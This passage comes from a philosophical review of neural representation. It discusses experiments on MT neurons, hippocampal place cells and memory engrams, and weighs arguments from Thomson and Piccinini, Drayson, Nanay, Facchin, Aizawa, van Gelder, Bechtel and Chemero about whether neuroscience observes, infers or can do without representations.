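One of these studies compared the sensitivity of single neurons with the monkeys' own sensitivity. The researchers recorded from 60 MT neurons in two monkeys during the moving-dots task, in which only some of the dots moved together and the rest flickered at random. For each neuron, they calculated how well an observer could judge the direction from the firing of that neuron and an imaginary partner with the opposite preference. They then compared the observer's threshold with the monkey's, meaning the percentage of dots that had to move together for each to be right 82% of the time. For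 76% of the neurons, the two thresholds were within a factor of two of each other. In one case, the threshold was 4.4% for the neuron and 6.1% for the monkey, so the neuron was slightly more sensitive.

In the stimulation experiment, the researchers placed an electrode at 62 sites in three monkeys, each among neurons that shared a preferred direction. The dots moved in that direction or the opposite one, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two lights. On half of the trials, in random order, a current of 10 microamps ran through the electrode while the dots were visible. The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of those they chose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often. At one site the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and at another site the equivalent figure was 20.1%.

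The current very likely changed a signal about motion rather than simply pushing the eyes towards one of the lights. The required eye movements varied widely between experiments and had no fixed connection with a direction of motion. The effect also shrank or disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field to which the stimulated neurons responded. In one case, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, whose neurons responded most to opposite directions of motion, shifted the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

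In the remaining study, a toxin destroyed small parts of MT. The next day, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction on the affected side of its visual field, but it judged the orientation of stationary gratings as well as before. It recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost the whole of MT on one side, had a smaller but permanent impairment. Other pathways can therefore partly compensate for the loss of MT, so MT only partly meets the requirement that the behaviour should fail without the activity.

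Together, these results are strong evidence that MT is sensitive to direction and that its activity is functional. They provide much less evidence of specificity or invariance, because the researchers matched the speed and position of the dots to those that the neurons responded to most strongly, and most MT neurons also respond to depth. Newsome and colleagues note that their results do not imply that most motion perception depends on MT.

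A non-realist can accept all of this. The current made the neurons fire in a way that normally follows leftward motion, say, and the firing had its normal effect on the monkey's choice. Current and dots can substitute for each other because both change the firing rate. A realist would add that the current made the monkey's brain misrepresent the dots. To justify this, they need a standard of correctness from outside the experiment, such as Shea's idea that the content is whatever explains how the monkey gets its juice. Thomson and Piccinini think that manipulations like this one amount to observing representations, but they too rely on a theory of content to interpret the data. The experiment supports realism about vehicles more directly, because it shows that researchers can find a state by its physical properties and change behaviour by changing that state.

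### Place cells and where the animal is going

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded from 76 cells in the hippocampus and nearby tissue in 23 rats. Eight of the cells fired only or mostly when the rat was in a certain part of a small platform and facing in a certain direction. Some of these also needed another stimulus, and the clearest example fired only if an experimenter was also gently holding the rat by its shoulder and upper arm.

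To find out what the cells were responding to, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky rotated the platform, switched off sources of noise and blocked parts of the view. In the clearest example, the cell stopped firing in the dark, but they found no single object or sound that the cells depended on. They suspected but had not proved that several cues could each keep a cell firing in its usual place.

These recordings are evidence that the cells are sensitive to location and, more tentatively, that their firing is invariant to particular cues. But a cell that fires only when someone is holding the rat is not very specific to location. The recordings also do not test functionality, because the researchers did not alter the firing. The proposal that the hippocampus contains a map went well beyond the evidence from eight cells, although Pohl and colleagues cite later work in which researchers could infer an animal's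 position from the activity of the whole population.

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky speculated that an "intention to move" might activate the cells for the places that come next. Later studies have found that place cells track where an animal is going. In *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, Grieves, Wood and Dudchenko (2016) trained eight rats to run from a start box to one of three food boxes. Two of the four routes led to the middle box, and all four began with the same stretch of maze. They found 48 cells whose firing in this shared stretch clearly depended on the journey ahead. Of these, 46 fired differently on a single route than on the others, and the other two fired alike on both routes to the middle box.

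This result is slightly less decisive than it looks, because 15 of the 46 cells were selective for a route to one of the outer boxes. Each outer box had only one route, so those cells could have been responding to either the route or the destination. Excluding them leaves 31 cells for the route and two for the destination, which still clearly favours the route.

Other work gives the goal a larger role. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, found that place cells fired more when the animal moved in some directions than in others, and that the preferred directions converged near the goal. When the goal moved, the point of convergence moved towards its new position. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (2026) describes a faster pattern, in which activity passes six to twelve times a second from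 cells that prefer places at or behind the animal to cells that prefer places ahead of it. These sweeps indicate the direction of the goal.

Such cells are not invariant to the animal's plans, as the formulas define invariance. For example, a cell might fire at one spot on every run along a certain route and never fire there on other routes. Its invariance to route at that spot would be 0, because location alone does not determine whether it fires, but location and route together do.

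It is unclear whether place cells represent the animal's location, its route, the direction of its goal or some combination. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, mentions the dispute between current location and intended direction, and argues that we can understand what talk of representation contributes to science without first defining representation. On this account, such talk helps researchers describe the brain in terms of a model, like a map, and keep track of which parts of the brain should correspond to which parts of the model. A non-realist could use place-cell research in this way. Correlations alone can't settle what the cells represent, any more than they can for depth and direction in MT, but the dispute doesn't show that there is no fact about it.

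Direct evidence of functionality came much later. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson, Descamps and colleagues trained mice to run along a virtual track and lick for sugar water in a reward zone. They found cells that were most active in the reward zone and used light to activate them when the mouse was only halfway along the track. About 14 of the targeted cells responded in an average session, and the mice licked more at that point, as if they had already arrived. Activating a larger number of cells that were not tied to a particular place did not increase licking. When the researchers activated cells that were most active at the start of the track, the mice did not lick more but tended to run past the reward zone.

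A realist can explain both results by saying that the mice were mistaken about where they were. A non-realist can reply that mice normally lick in the reward zone and run fast near the start, so each group of cells may simply promote the behaviour that usually accompanies its firing. A task in which the same place requires different behaviour on different occasions would help decide between these explanations.

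### Reactivating a memory with light

Memories are a harder case than location because what a memory is about may no longer be present, unlike the location of a rat on the platform. The physical trace of a memory is called an engram. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) tested whether reactivating the cells that had been active during an experience would bring back the behaviour the animal had learned from it.

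The researchers genetically modified cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, so that active cells would produce a protein that makes them fire under blue light. A drug blocked this labelling until the researchers withdrew it. The experiment then had three stages:

1. The mice got used to a harmless box, A, where they hardly froze with the light on or off.
2. The researchers stopped the drug and gave the mice electric shocks in a different box, B, which labelled the cells that were active there.
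3. They restored the drug, returned the mice to box A and switched the light on and off.

The 12 mice in the main group froze about 15% of the time with the light on and significantly less with it off. Freezing with the light on rose to about 25% when the researchers shortened the drug-free period, which reduced stray labelling, and to about 35% when they stimulated both sides of the brain. Mice typically freeze about 60% of the time when they return to the place where they received shocks.

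Light did not increase freezing in mice that had received no shocks, or in mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. It also did not increase freezing in mice that had received shocks in B but whose labelled cells were those active in a third box, C. The cells active in B and C overlapped only as much as expected by chance.

The experiment mainly supports functionality. The small overlap between boxes also suggests that the cells are sensitive to where the mouse is. But Liu and colleagues did not systematically vary the features of box B, so the experiment provides little evidence about specificity or invariance. They also could not completely rule out that the memory was partly of a tone that had accompanied the shocks. They point out that they showed the cells were sufficient for the freezing but not that they were necessary, since other parts of the hippocampus might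 produce it independently.

The experiment appeals to realists because the mouse freezes in a safe box, apparently due to neural activity that is about a different box. A non-realist can say that the shocks strengthened a path from these cells to freezing, and that the light activated the same path. The control groups fit both descriptions. They show that freezing depends on which cells fire and on what the mouse has learned, so it is not a simple reflex, but a learned connection need not represent anything.

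More recent work also complicates the idea that the labelled cells are themselves the vehicle. Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, used light to activate labelled cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. This made mice avoid part of a neutral arena that corresponded to where they had previously been shocked. In mice running on a track, however, the light increased the firing of 22% of labelled cells and 19% of unlabelled ones, which is not a significant difference. Place cells kept their preferred locations, and pairs of cells largely kept their usual tendency to fire together.

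Jou and colleagues conclude that the light triggers patterns that the network has already stored, and they take this as evidence that engrams exist. Their brain region, labelling method and task differed from those in the 2012 experiment, so their findings may not apply to it. If they do, the vehicle of the memory is probably a pattern across the whole network, and the labelled cells only trigger it.

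## Whether representations are observed or inferred

Realists and non-realists can each describe the stimulation of MT, or the reactivation of a memory with light, in their own terms, but Thomson and Piccinini think experiments like these should end the dispute. Philosophers have usually treated neural representations as theoretical posits, i.e. unobserved things that a theory introduces to explain behaviour, and have argued about whether the theory is good enough to believe. Thomson and Piccinini reject this starting point because they think neuroscientists routinely observe representations in the laboratory.

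### The argument from observation

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A neural signal that meets certain criteria is a representation.
2. Experimenters routinely establish that neural signals meet these criteria.
3. So experimenters routinely observe and manipulate neural representations.
4. What experimenters routinely observe and manipulate is real.
5. So neural representations are as real as neurons and action potentials.

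There are six criteria, three for sensory signals and three for motor signals:

| Sensory signals | Motor signals |
|---|---|
| The signal carries information about something outside the system. | The signal correlates with a future state of the body or its surroundings. |
| Similar signals go with similar external states. | Similar signals go with similar future states. |
| The system uses the signal to guide behaviour. | The signal causes movements that bring the future state about. |

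MT meets the sensory criteria, since its orderly columns track the direction of motion and stimulating them changes a monkey's choices. The primary motor cortex meets the motor criteria. Its activity rises about a tenth of a second before a monkey moves its hand, different neurons fire most before movements in different directions, and stimulating the area makes the body move.

The evidence for premise 2 is therefore strong, but premise 1 is more doubtful. The criteria do not include error or biological function, although Thomson and Piccinini's own definitions of content do. The metal strip in a thermostat carries information about the temperature, takes similar shapes at similar temperatures and controls the furnace, so it seems to meet all the sensory criteria. Thomson and Piccinini deny that electrical activity in a muscle fibre represents movement, even though it precedes and causes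 movement. They reserve the word "representation" for the goal-directed commands that the muscles receive. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on goals, which are not part of the criteria.

### What counts as observing

Drayson objects to the idea that anyone has observed a representation in a sense that matters. The argument needs researchers to have observed representations. It also needs observation to give us a better reason to believe in them than a well-supported theory would, because otherwise the debate is where it was before. According to Drayson, no sense of "observe" makes both of these claims true:

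- Observing might mean perceiving with the unaided senses. Some empiricists do think this gives us a special reason for belief, but nobody has perceived a neuron's firing in this way, let alone a representation.
- It might include the use of instruments whose output needs no interpretation, such as a magnifying glass or a stethoscope. An electrode that measures the voltage of a single neuron may qualify. But what it lets us observe is neural activity, and we still have to work out whether the activity is a representation.
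- It might include inferring something from other observations. Researchers have "observed" representations in this sense, but realists have always said that we can infer representations from data.

With brain imaging, we have to infer even neural activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in the oxygen content of blood. To make an image, researchers subtract the results for one task from those for another and average many scans. The colours show how likely it is that an area was active, not how active it was. Drayson compares this to detecting rain by looking at puddles, which can be good evidence of rain but don't let us observe it.

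Piccinini told Drayson in 2025 that he is a scientific realist, so it is unclear why he would want representations to be more than well-supported posits. If Thomson and Piccinini mean only that the experiments support a theory that posits representations, they are taking the realist side in the old debate.

### Ohm's law and theories of content

Thomson and Piccinini acknowledge that observation can depend on theory. When Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley recorded the shape of an action potential in 1939, they needed Ohm's law, which relates voltage to current and resistance, to measure tiny changes in voltage across a single nerve fibre. But the case for Ohm's law did not depend on any view about how nerves work. A measurement can therefore rely on a theory and still settle a dispute, provided the theory is not part of the dispute.

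This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all use of theory turns observation into inference. Applying a concept doesn't turn observation into inference either. An anatomist needs the concept of a pump to recognise a heart as one, but it would be odd to deny that the anatomist has observed a pump. The electrodes and statistics behind the six criteria, like Ohm's law, work the same way whatever one thinks about representation. But many non-realists deny the premise that every signal meeting the criteria is a representation, whereas people agree on what pumps do.

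Scientists can also test an instrument on a known case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* gives the example of a spectrometer. If the spectrometer correctly shows the Balmer series, a known pattern of lines in hydrogen's spectrum, we have more reason to trust its other results, though such checks are fallible. A theory of content has no obvious equivalent. We know that maps and written words are representations, but they get their meaning from the people who use them. To calibrate a test for neural representation, we would need a brain state that both sides already accept as a representation, and there isn't one.

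Thomson and Piccinini add that experimental neuroscientists already agree that such signals are representations. Surveys suggest that neuroscientists are less sure, and agreement about how to use the word "representation" would not show that the signals have content.

### Spraying electrons

Drayson thinks a more promising version of the argument would rely on manipulation instead of observation. The idea comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who in 1983 described an experiment to look for free quarks, particles whose charge is a fraction of an electron's. Physicists suspended a tiny ball of niobium in a magnetic field. The ball was superconducting, so it would keep its charge. They then gradually changed that charge by spraying the ball with electrons or with positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons. If the charge passed from negative to positive at a third of an electron's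 charge away from zero, rather than at zero, there was a quark on the ball. Hacking concluded of the electrons and positrons that "if you can spray them, they are real".

The physicists were using electrons as a tool to investigate something else, rather than testing whether electrons exist. Hacking thinks that this use justifies believing in electrons. His view, called entity realism, doesn't require anyone to observe an electron or believe any particular theory of electrons.

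One objection is that we have to believe something about an entity to use it. The physicists, for example, had to believe that electrons carry negative charge. According to Drayson, Alan Musgrave compares believing in an entity without any theory of it to believing in hobgoblins without any idea of what they are like or do. Entity realists can reply that they need only a few modest beliefs. Matthias Egg, for instance, distinguishes an entity's detectable properties, which instruments can measure, from its auxiliary properties, which we attribute to it only because of a theoretical model. On this version of entity realism, manipulation justifies belief in an entity only if we can infer its existence from detectable properties.

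### Matchboxes and motor representations

Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, applies Hacking's idea to motor representations, which represent things like the size and location of an object that someone is about to pick up. He sets two criteria for believing in a mental state of this kind:

- Changes in the state directly influence observable behaviour.
- Nonrepresentational processing of sensory input cannot straightforwardly explain those changes in behaviour.

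To meet the first, Nanay cites experiments in which researchers moved or resized a target while someone was reaching for it. People adjusted their reach mid-movement, almost always without noticing that the target had changed.

For the second, Nanay relies on an experiment with two British brands of matches, Swan Vestas and Scottish Bluebell. The Swan Vestas box is 25% larger. When people reached for a Scottish Bluebell box enlarged to the size of a Swan Vestas box, they opened their hand less widely than for a real Swan Vestas box. They opened it more widely for a shrunken Swan Vestas box than for a real Scottish Bluebell box of the same size. Their grip therefore depended partly on what they had learned about the brands. Nanay contrasts this with flowers that follow the sun, whose movements depend only on current input and have a well-understood mechanism.

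A critic could say that people have simply learned to grip in a certain way when they see certain colours. Nanay does not rule this out, so he offers a further case. Suppose you look at a cup, close your eyes and count to ten, and a friend tells you that she has moved the cup 10 cm to the left. You can still reach for it fairly successfully. To do so, you must combine your mental image of where the cup was with what your friend told you, and Nanay sees no way to explain this without representations.

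This is a stronger case, but it mainly supports the claim that the person represents where the cup is. One could accept this claim and still doubt that any particular pattern of neural activity has the content "the cup is there". Nanay also limits his conclusion to motor representations and the mental imagery that guides action, and points out that this conclusion is compatible with there being no beliefs or desires.

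### What the experimenter manipulates

Drayson's main objection to Nanay is that these experimenters manipulated targets and matchboxes, not representations. They changed the objects, saw behaviour change, and inferred that a representation in between had changed too. Hacking's physicists did not come to believe in electrons by changing the charge on the ball by other means and then inferring that electrons must have been involved. Nanay's second criterion also requires us to compare a representational explanation with its rivals, which makes his argument look like an ordinary inference to the best explanation.

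Stimulating MT is much closer to spraying electrons, because the current acts directly on the neurons. But Drayson argues that it still affects only neural properties. Firing rate is a detectable property in Egg's sense, while content is an auxiliary one because we need a theory of content to attribute it. The experiment might therefore justify entity realism about a certain kind of firing but not about representations.

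Drayson makes a similar argument about vehicles. Nanay holds elsewhere that experiments can establish claims about particular events without theory, but not claims about types of event. Calling a burst of firing a vehicle assigns it to a type, because other bursts can be instances of the same representation. This is a problem for Nanay's version of entity realism, but less of one for Hacking's. Electrons are a type too, and if experiments could never justify belief in types, spraying electrons would not justify belief in electrons.

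Experiments on memory come closest to using a representation as a tool. Thomson and Piccinini describe one in which researchers labelled the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber. They later activated these cells with light while giving the mice electric shocks. When the mice returned to the harmless chamber, they froze, although they had never received a shock there. The researchers used the labelled cells to create a false memory, much as the physicists used electrons to change a charge. However, this only required the cells to fire again when the mice were back in the chamber. A non-realist can say that the researchers exploited this correlation between the cells' firing and the chamber, and that the cells' supposed content played no part.

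### Looking for a map in the brain

Facchin, in *Neural representations unobserved*, gives a different argument against the claim that researchers have observed representations. It is aimed at mechanists, who explain a capacity by describing the physical parts responsible for it and how they interact. If representations belong in such explanations, they have to be concrete parts of the brain that researchers could observe, and their content has to make a causal difference. But the vehicle, the physical state that carries the content, seems to produce all the effects. Structural representations, such as maps, offer a solution, since a map's shape determines both what it represents and where its user ends up. Piccinini, in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, accordingly holds that neural representations are structural and that researchers have observed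 them.

Facchin again uses Gładziejewski's four conditions on structural representations. The first, structural similarity, requires each relevant part of the vehicle to correspond to one part of the target. A map that used one dot for both Paris and Rome would fail this condition. Facchin then looks for a vehicle that meets all four conditions, starting with single neurons.

A single neuron's response has no obvious parts that could correspond to parts of a target. We could divide it into spikes or fractions of a firing rate, but neuroscientists do not claim that the first spike in a burst represents the left end of a bar.

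Maps in the cortex look more promising, but Facchin argues that the brain does not use their layout. Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and the somatosensory cortex contains a similar map of the body. Facchin argues that if we could move the neurons while keeping all their connections, the animal would presumably behave as before. He also cites an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, who connected infrared sensors to the somatosensory cortex of rats. Rats whose sensor arrangement did not match the map of the body learned more slowly than rats whose arrangement did, but they eventually performed as well.

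Thomson and Piccinini cite the same experiment as evidence that animals do rely on such maps, because rats become disoriented if researchers scramble the connections after the rats have learned to use them. The two findings are compatible, since a rat needs each sensor to keep driving the same cells, but those cells do not have to lie in any particular order. This supports Facchin's view about layout, though the cells might still mirror the world in some other way.

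In the hippocampus, the tendency of one place cell to activate another mirrors the distance between the places they respond to, and changing that tendency would change behaviour. Facchin denies that place cells correspond one-to-one to places, because they also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events. This seems too quick. A cell that responds to an odour and to one corner of a maze still corresponds to only one corner, unlike a dot on a map that stands for both Paris and Rome. Facchin's deeper worry is that similarity alone can't determine whether the cell represents the corner or the odour. A realist can follow Shea and say that this depends on which relation explains how the animal performs its task.

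The objection is stronger for the motor cortex. As a young animal develops, more sites there come to control several body parts, while its movements improve. If moving well depended on a one-to-one correspondence between sites and body parts, we would expect such sites to become less common as movement improved.

Facchin also considers the set of all patterns that a brain area can produce. Similar objects often evoke similar patterns, so this set mirrors the set of objects. But the parts of a physical thing have to exist together, and the area can produce only one pattern at a time. The set of patterns is therefore an abstraction, so it can't be a component of a mechanism.

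Facchin concludes that mechanists must give up either representations or mechanistic explanation. He doesn't think other kinds of representation would help, because detectors may be mere relays and the content of an arbitrary symbol has no causal role.

Facchin considers several replies. One is that neural responses are the wrong place to look, since a map does not have to respond to what it represents. He answers that researchers claim to have discovered neural maps by recording responses, so if this method is unsuitable, they have not observed any. Another reply is that the conditions are too strict. He thinks they are already the weakest available, and that content would lose its causal role without the condition about guiding action. Defenders might also point out that a good map can be distorted, as underground railway maps are. Facchin accepts local distortions, but says that something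 that breaks the rules everywhere is no longer a map. Others might locate the map in an abstract description of what the brain computes. He replies that mechanists need a physical part of the brain, and such a map would not be one.

Facchin's answer to a reply based on Dretske's work is less convincing. According to this reply, a neuron may respond to many things, but during a period of learning it acquires the function of representing only one of them. Facchin objects that brains never stop learning, since even adults can adapt to goggles that invert what they see. But a function can be definite at any given time and still change, just as an employee's duties can be clear each year and differ from one year to the next.

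If the dilemma succeeds, it affects only realists who need each individual vehicle to be a map. Facchin allows that a neural state might get its content from its place in a set of states whose relations mirror relations in the world. Realists can accept this if they give up the idea that a vehicle's content has effects because of the vehicle's own shape. If Drayson is right that we have only ever inferred representations, the fact that nobody has observed one is a weak objection to them.

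### Inferring representations from what they explain

Aizawa defends the inference in *The Evidence for Representations*. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner complained in 1957 that we "construct the ideas at will from the behavior to be explained", so that the ideas explain nothing. Aizawa replies that highly respected science relies on abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. His main example is Hodgkin and Huxley's Nobel Prize-winning work. Thomson and Piccinini treat the recording of action potentials as a model case of observation, but Aizawa suggests that researchers infer even a neuron's firing rate from an electronic device's readings.

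This is a good reason not to reject abduction in general, but, as Aizawa acknowledges, it doesn't show that any particular abduction is sound. Skinner's complaint still applies when the behaviour is the only evidence for what supposedly explains it. Aizawa points out that scientists often combine inferences from behaviour with recordings from single cells. His example is Tolman's inference to cognitive maps and O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's later recordings from the hippocampus. He says philosophers do not yet have a theory of how the two kinds of evidence fit together.

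Suppose a monkey in a working memory experiment sees a red square, waits ten seconds in front of a blank screen, and then picks the red square over a blue circle. Information can't increase along a causal chain, so something inside the monkey must have carried information about the square during the wait. Thomson and Piccinini call this inferring a representation and describe it as a useful first step before observing one.

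A monkey's success at a memory task does not show what the monkey stores. In one such task, the monkey has to remember where a light appeared and look there after a delay, so it could store either the location of the light or the eye movement it is about to make. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex while monkeys did a version of the task in which they sometimes had to look in the opposite direction from the light. 59% of the neurons followed the location of the light and 25% followed the movement. The monkeys' success did not guarantee this result, so the recordings provided a check that Skinner thought was missing.

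The check favours one hypothesis about what information the neurons carry over another, but it does not favour representations over relays. Abduction, as Aizawa defines it, also doesn't provide a way to choose between rival explanations, which is why he distinguishes it from inference to the best explanation. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that explanations based on causal mediators are as useful as those based on representations, and that the standard of evidence for representations should be higher. They suggest that this standard should depend, for example, on how later computations use the state. In the memory task, one might test whether the same stored signal leads the monkey to look towards the light or away from it, depending on a rule that the monkey learns only after the delay.

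## Eliminativism: explaining cognition without representations

If a chain of relays can explain why a monkey looks left, perhaps neuroscience doesn't need representations at all. Eliminativists think so, but they defend at least three different claims:

- No neural state is a representation.
- A finished science of the mind will not mention neural representations.
- A particular theory that mentions representations would explain just as much without them.

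Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Even if no representations exist, scientists might still refer to them in a finished science, as physicists refer to ideal gases. Adrian Downey takes roughly this view of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input. Scientists might also be able to explain walking without representations even if they need them to explain planning. Some scientists would drop the word "representation" because its meaning is unclear, but they could still think that representations exist.

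Many arguments for eliminativism generalise from a single case. They support a conclusion about the whole science of the mind only if that case resembles the rest of cognition.

### The centrifugal governor

The most famous case is James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed when its load or steam pressure changes. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered the governor as a model of how a cognitive system might work without computing or representing anything, though he did not think the governor itself was cognitive.

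For contrast, he imagined a governor that does compute. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), quotes its instructions, which amount to the following cycle:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the throttle valve.
4. Move the valve and start again.

This device needs an internal state that stands for the speed, because it has to compare the measured value with another one. Watt's governor has no such steps. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the valve. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

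Van Gelder describes the motion of the arms with this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, and n is a gearing constant, so the spindle turns at speed nω. The left side is the angular acceleration of the arms. Each term on the right describes one influence on it:

- (nω)² cos θ sin θ is the outward effect of the spinning, which increases with the square of the speed.
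- (g/l) sin θ is the effect of gravity, which pulls the arms down. g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the length of the arms.
- r(dθ/dt) is friction at the hinges, which opposes any movement. Without it, the arms would keep swinging back and forth around their resting position.

This equation treats the engine speed as fixed. A second equation, which van Gelder leaves schematic, describes how the engine speed changes with the valve setting, which depends on the angle θ. The angle and the speed therefore affect each other, so the two equations are coupled.

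Suppose the arms are 40 cm long and the spindle turns at 6 radians per second, or about 57 turns a minute. The arms stay at a constant angle θ when the effects of spinning and gravity cancel out. At that point cos θ = g/(l(nω)²) = 9.8/(0.4 × 36) ≈ 0.68, so θ is about 47°. At 7 radians per second, or about 67 turns a minute, the angle would be 60°.

If the load drops and the spindle suddenly speeds up from 6 to 7 radians per second, the arms are still at 47° at first, but by the equation they accelerate outward at about 6.5 radians per second squared. The valve starts to close as soon as they rise, so it is already cutting the steam well before they reach 60°. The governor never finishes measuring the speed before it starts to correct it.

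### Does the arm angle stand for the speed?

Van Gelder takes a representation to be a state that stands in for some other state of affairs and so enables a system to behave appropriately towards it. He gives several reasons for denying that the angle of the arms stands in for the speed of the engine, and Bechtel answers each of them.

One reason is that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, which suggests the notion isn't useful here. Bechtel replies that an explanation can rely on a representation without using the word. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to encode the speed in a form that the linkage could use. If someone didn't understand the governor, we would start by pointing out how the arms register the speed.

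Van Gelder also argues that correlation isn't enough for representation, and that the angle and the speed correlate properly only at equilibrium. In the example above, an angle of 47° goes with 57 turns a minute at one moment and with 67 at the next. Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't enough. On his account, a representation carries information about something for a user, here the valve. He doesn't think the lag matters, because representations can be wrong. Following Millikan, he points out that a radiation detector's alarms would represent leaks even if there were never a leak.

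Van Gelder considers his deepest reason to be that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other. He thinks this relationship is too subtle and complex to be described as one thing standing for another. Bechtel answers that a state can stand in for something and also help to change it. This seems right. A driver who watches the speedometer while pressing the accelerator is part of a similar loop, and the needle still stands for the car's speed.

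Bechtel therefore shows that continuous coupling is compatible with representation. It is less clear that the governor contains a representation, because his conditions are easy to meet. A gun's firing pin also carries information about the trigger to something that uses it, so Bechtel's account still has to meet Ramsey's job description challenge. Watt also gave the governor's arms their function, whereas a realist about the brain needs functions that come from evolution or learning.

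Bechtel suspects that advocates of dynamical models mostly object to sentence-like symbols, not to stand-ins in general. Van Gelder and Robert Port gave some support for this in 1995, when they wrote that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation" and listed states and parameter settings among the possible representations. The governor is therefore best taken as a case in which one theory may not need representations, not as proof that the brain has none.

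### The redundancy argument

In *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance* (2000), Chemero divides anti-representationalism into an ontological thesis about what cognitive systems contain and an epistemological thesis about how to explain them. He applies a teleological definition of representation to some of the models that had inspired anti-representationalists. He then gives reason to think that the ontological thesis is false, given the assumptions that define the debate.

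The epistemological thesis can survive this, because a system might contain representations that nobody needs to mention. The argument for it goes roughly as follows:

1. A complete dynamical model of a system predicts everything the system does.
2. Describing some of the system's states as representations adds no further predictions.
3. A description that adds no predictions is redundant in an explanation.
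4. So once we have the complete dynamical model, representational descriptions are redundant.

Scott Kelso's work on finger movements shows why this is attractive. If you wag both index fingers slowly, you can comfortably move them in mirror image, both inwards and then both outwards, or in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If you speed up while moving them in parallel, at some point you will slip into the mirror-image pattern. Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz explained this with one variable φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

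dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The mirror-image pattern is φ = 0° and the parallel pattern is φ = 180°. Near 180°, a small deviation ε changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε, so the parallel pattern is stable only while b/a is above 1/4. When b/a is 1, the rate is −3aε and deviations shrink. The ratio falls as the fingers move faster. If it reaches 0.2, the rate is +0.2aε, and deviations grow until the fingers end up in the mirror-image pattern. Nothing in this explanation stands for a finger, a goal or a plan.

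Premise 1 is true by definition if "complete" means that the model leaves out nothing relevant to behaviour. But few dynamical models are complete in this sense. The equation for the fingers, for example, explains the switch without describing how the nervous system produces it. According to Zednik (2011), people generally see dynamical research as a search for laws and computational research as a search for mechanisms. If that is right, a law about φ and a representational account of the underlying mechanism could both be correct.

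Premise 3 is more doubtful. If a description had to add predictions to be worth having, a complete description of an engine's atoms would make the equation of the governor redundant too. We keep the equation because it shows what matters, and representational descriptions might do the same. If an engineer replaced Watt's swinging arms with an electronic speed sensor, the new governor would need a different equation, but both governors would work by using an internal state that stands for the speed. Chemero could reply that both use a state that *depends* on the speed, and that saying it "stands for" the speed adds nothing. The argument is therefore strongest for systems in which the internal state always depends on the thing it is supposed to represent.

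Verdejo (2015), in *The systematicity challenge to anti-representational dynamicism*, gives a different reason for thinking that dynamical explanations leave something out. Abilities are systematic if an animal that has one also has others like it. Verdejo defines systematicity purely in terms of behaviour, to avoid assuming representations from the start. He considers the honey bee's waggle dance, in which the angle indicates the direction of food relative to the sun and the duration of each waggling run indicates the distance. A bee that can signal distant food to the left can also signal nearby food to the right. Verdejo concludes that dynamical theories without representations fail to capture the fact that these dances exercise the same capacities.

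A dynamicist could try to explain all the dances with one set of equations that has one parameter for the angle and another for the duration. This would capture what the dances have in common. But the parameters would vary with the direction and distance of the food and control the dance, so they would be obvious candidates for representations.

### Tasks that concern absent or abstract things

The governor never has to deal with an engine that isn't there. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that examples of this kind are too easy. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it requires a system to do either of these things:

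- Respond to something absent, non-existent or merely possible.
- Respond alike to things that have no simple physical property in common.

Planning next year's holiday involves something absent, because next year's weather can't affect your choice today. A police officer sorting bicycles into stolen and legally owned ones has to respond to something abstract. A stolen bicycle may look exactly like a legally owned one, and it has nothing physical in common with a stolen painting. In such cases it is hard to see how people could behave appropriately unless something inside them stood in for the absent or abstract thing. As Bechtel reports the argument, long-range planning and decision making require representations at a higher level than the ones he finds in the governor.

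This is a good reply to anyone who generalises from the governor to all cognition. It also identifies what the governor lacks, which is any need to respond to something that isn't currently affecting it. But it doesn't refute someone who thinks that only some theories can do without representations, since Clark and Toribio can agree that many tasks are not representation-hungry. Bechtel himself credits dynamicists with making researchers ask whether each piece of behaviour requires higher-level representations.

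An eliminativist can also question whether a system must represent something absent in order to act on it. To act on something no longer present, the system needs a lasting effect of having encountered it, but not every lasting effect is a representation. The charge in Facchin's smoke alarm, for example, seems not to be one.

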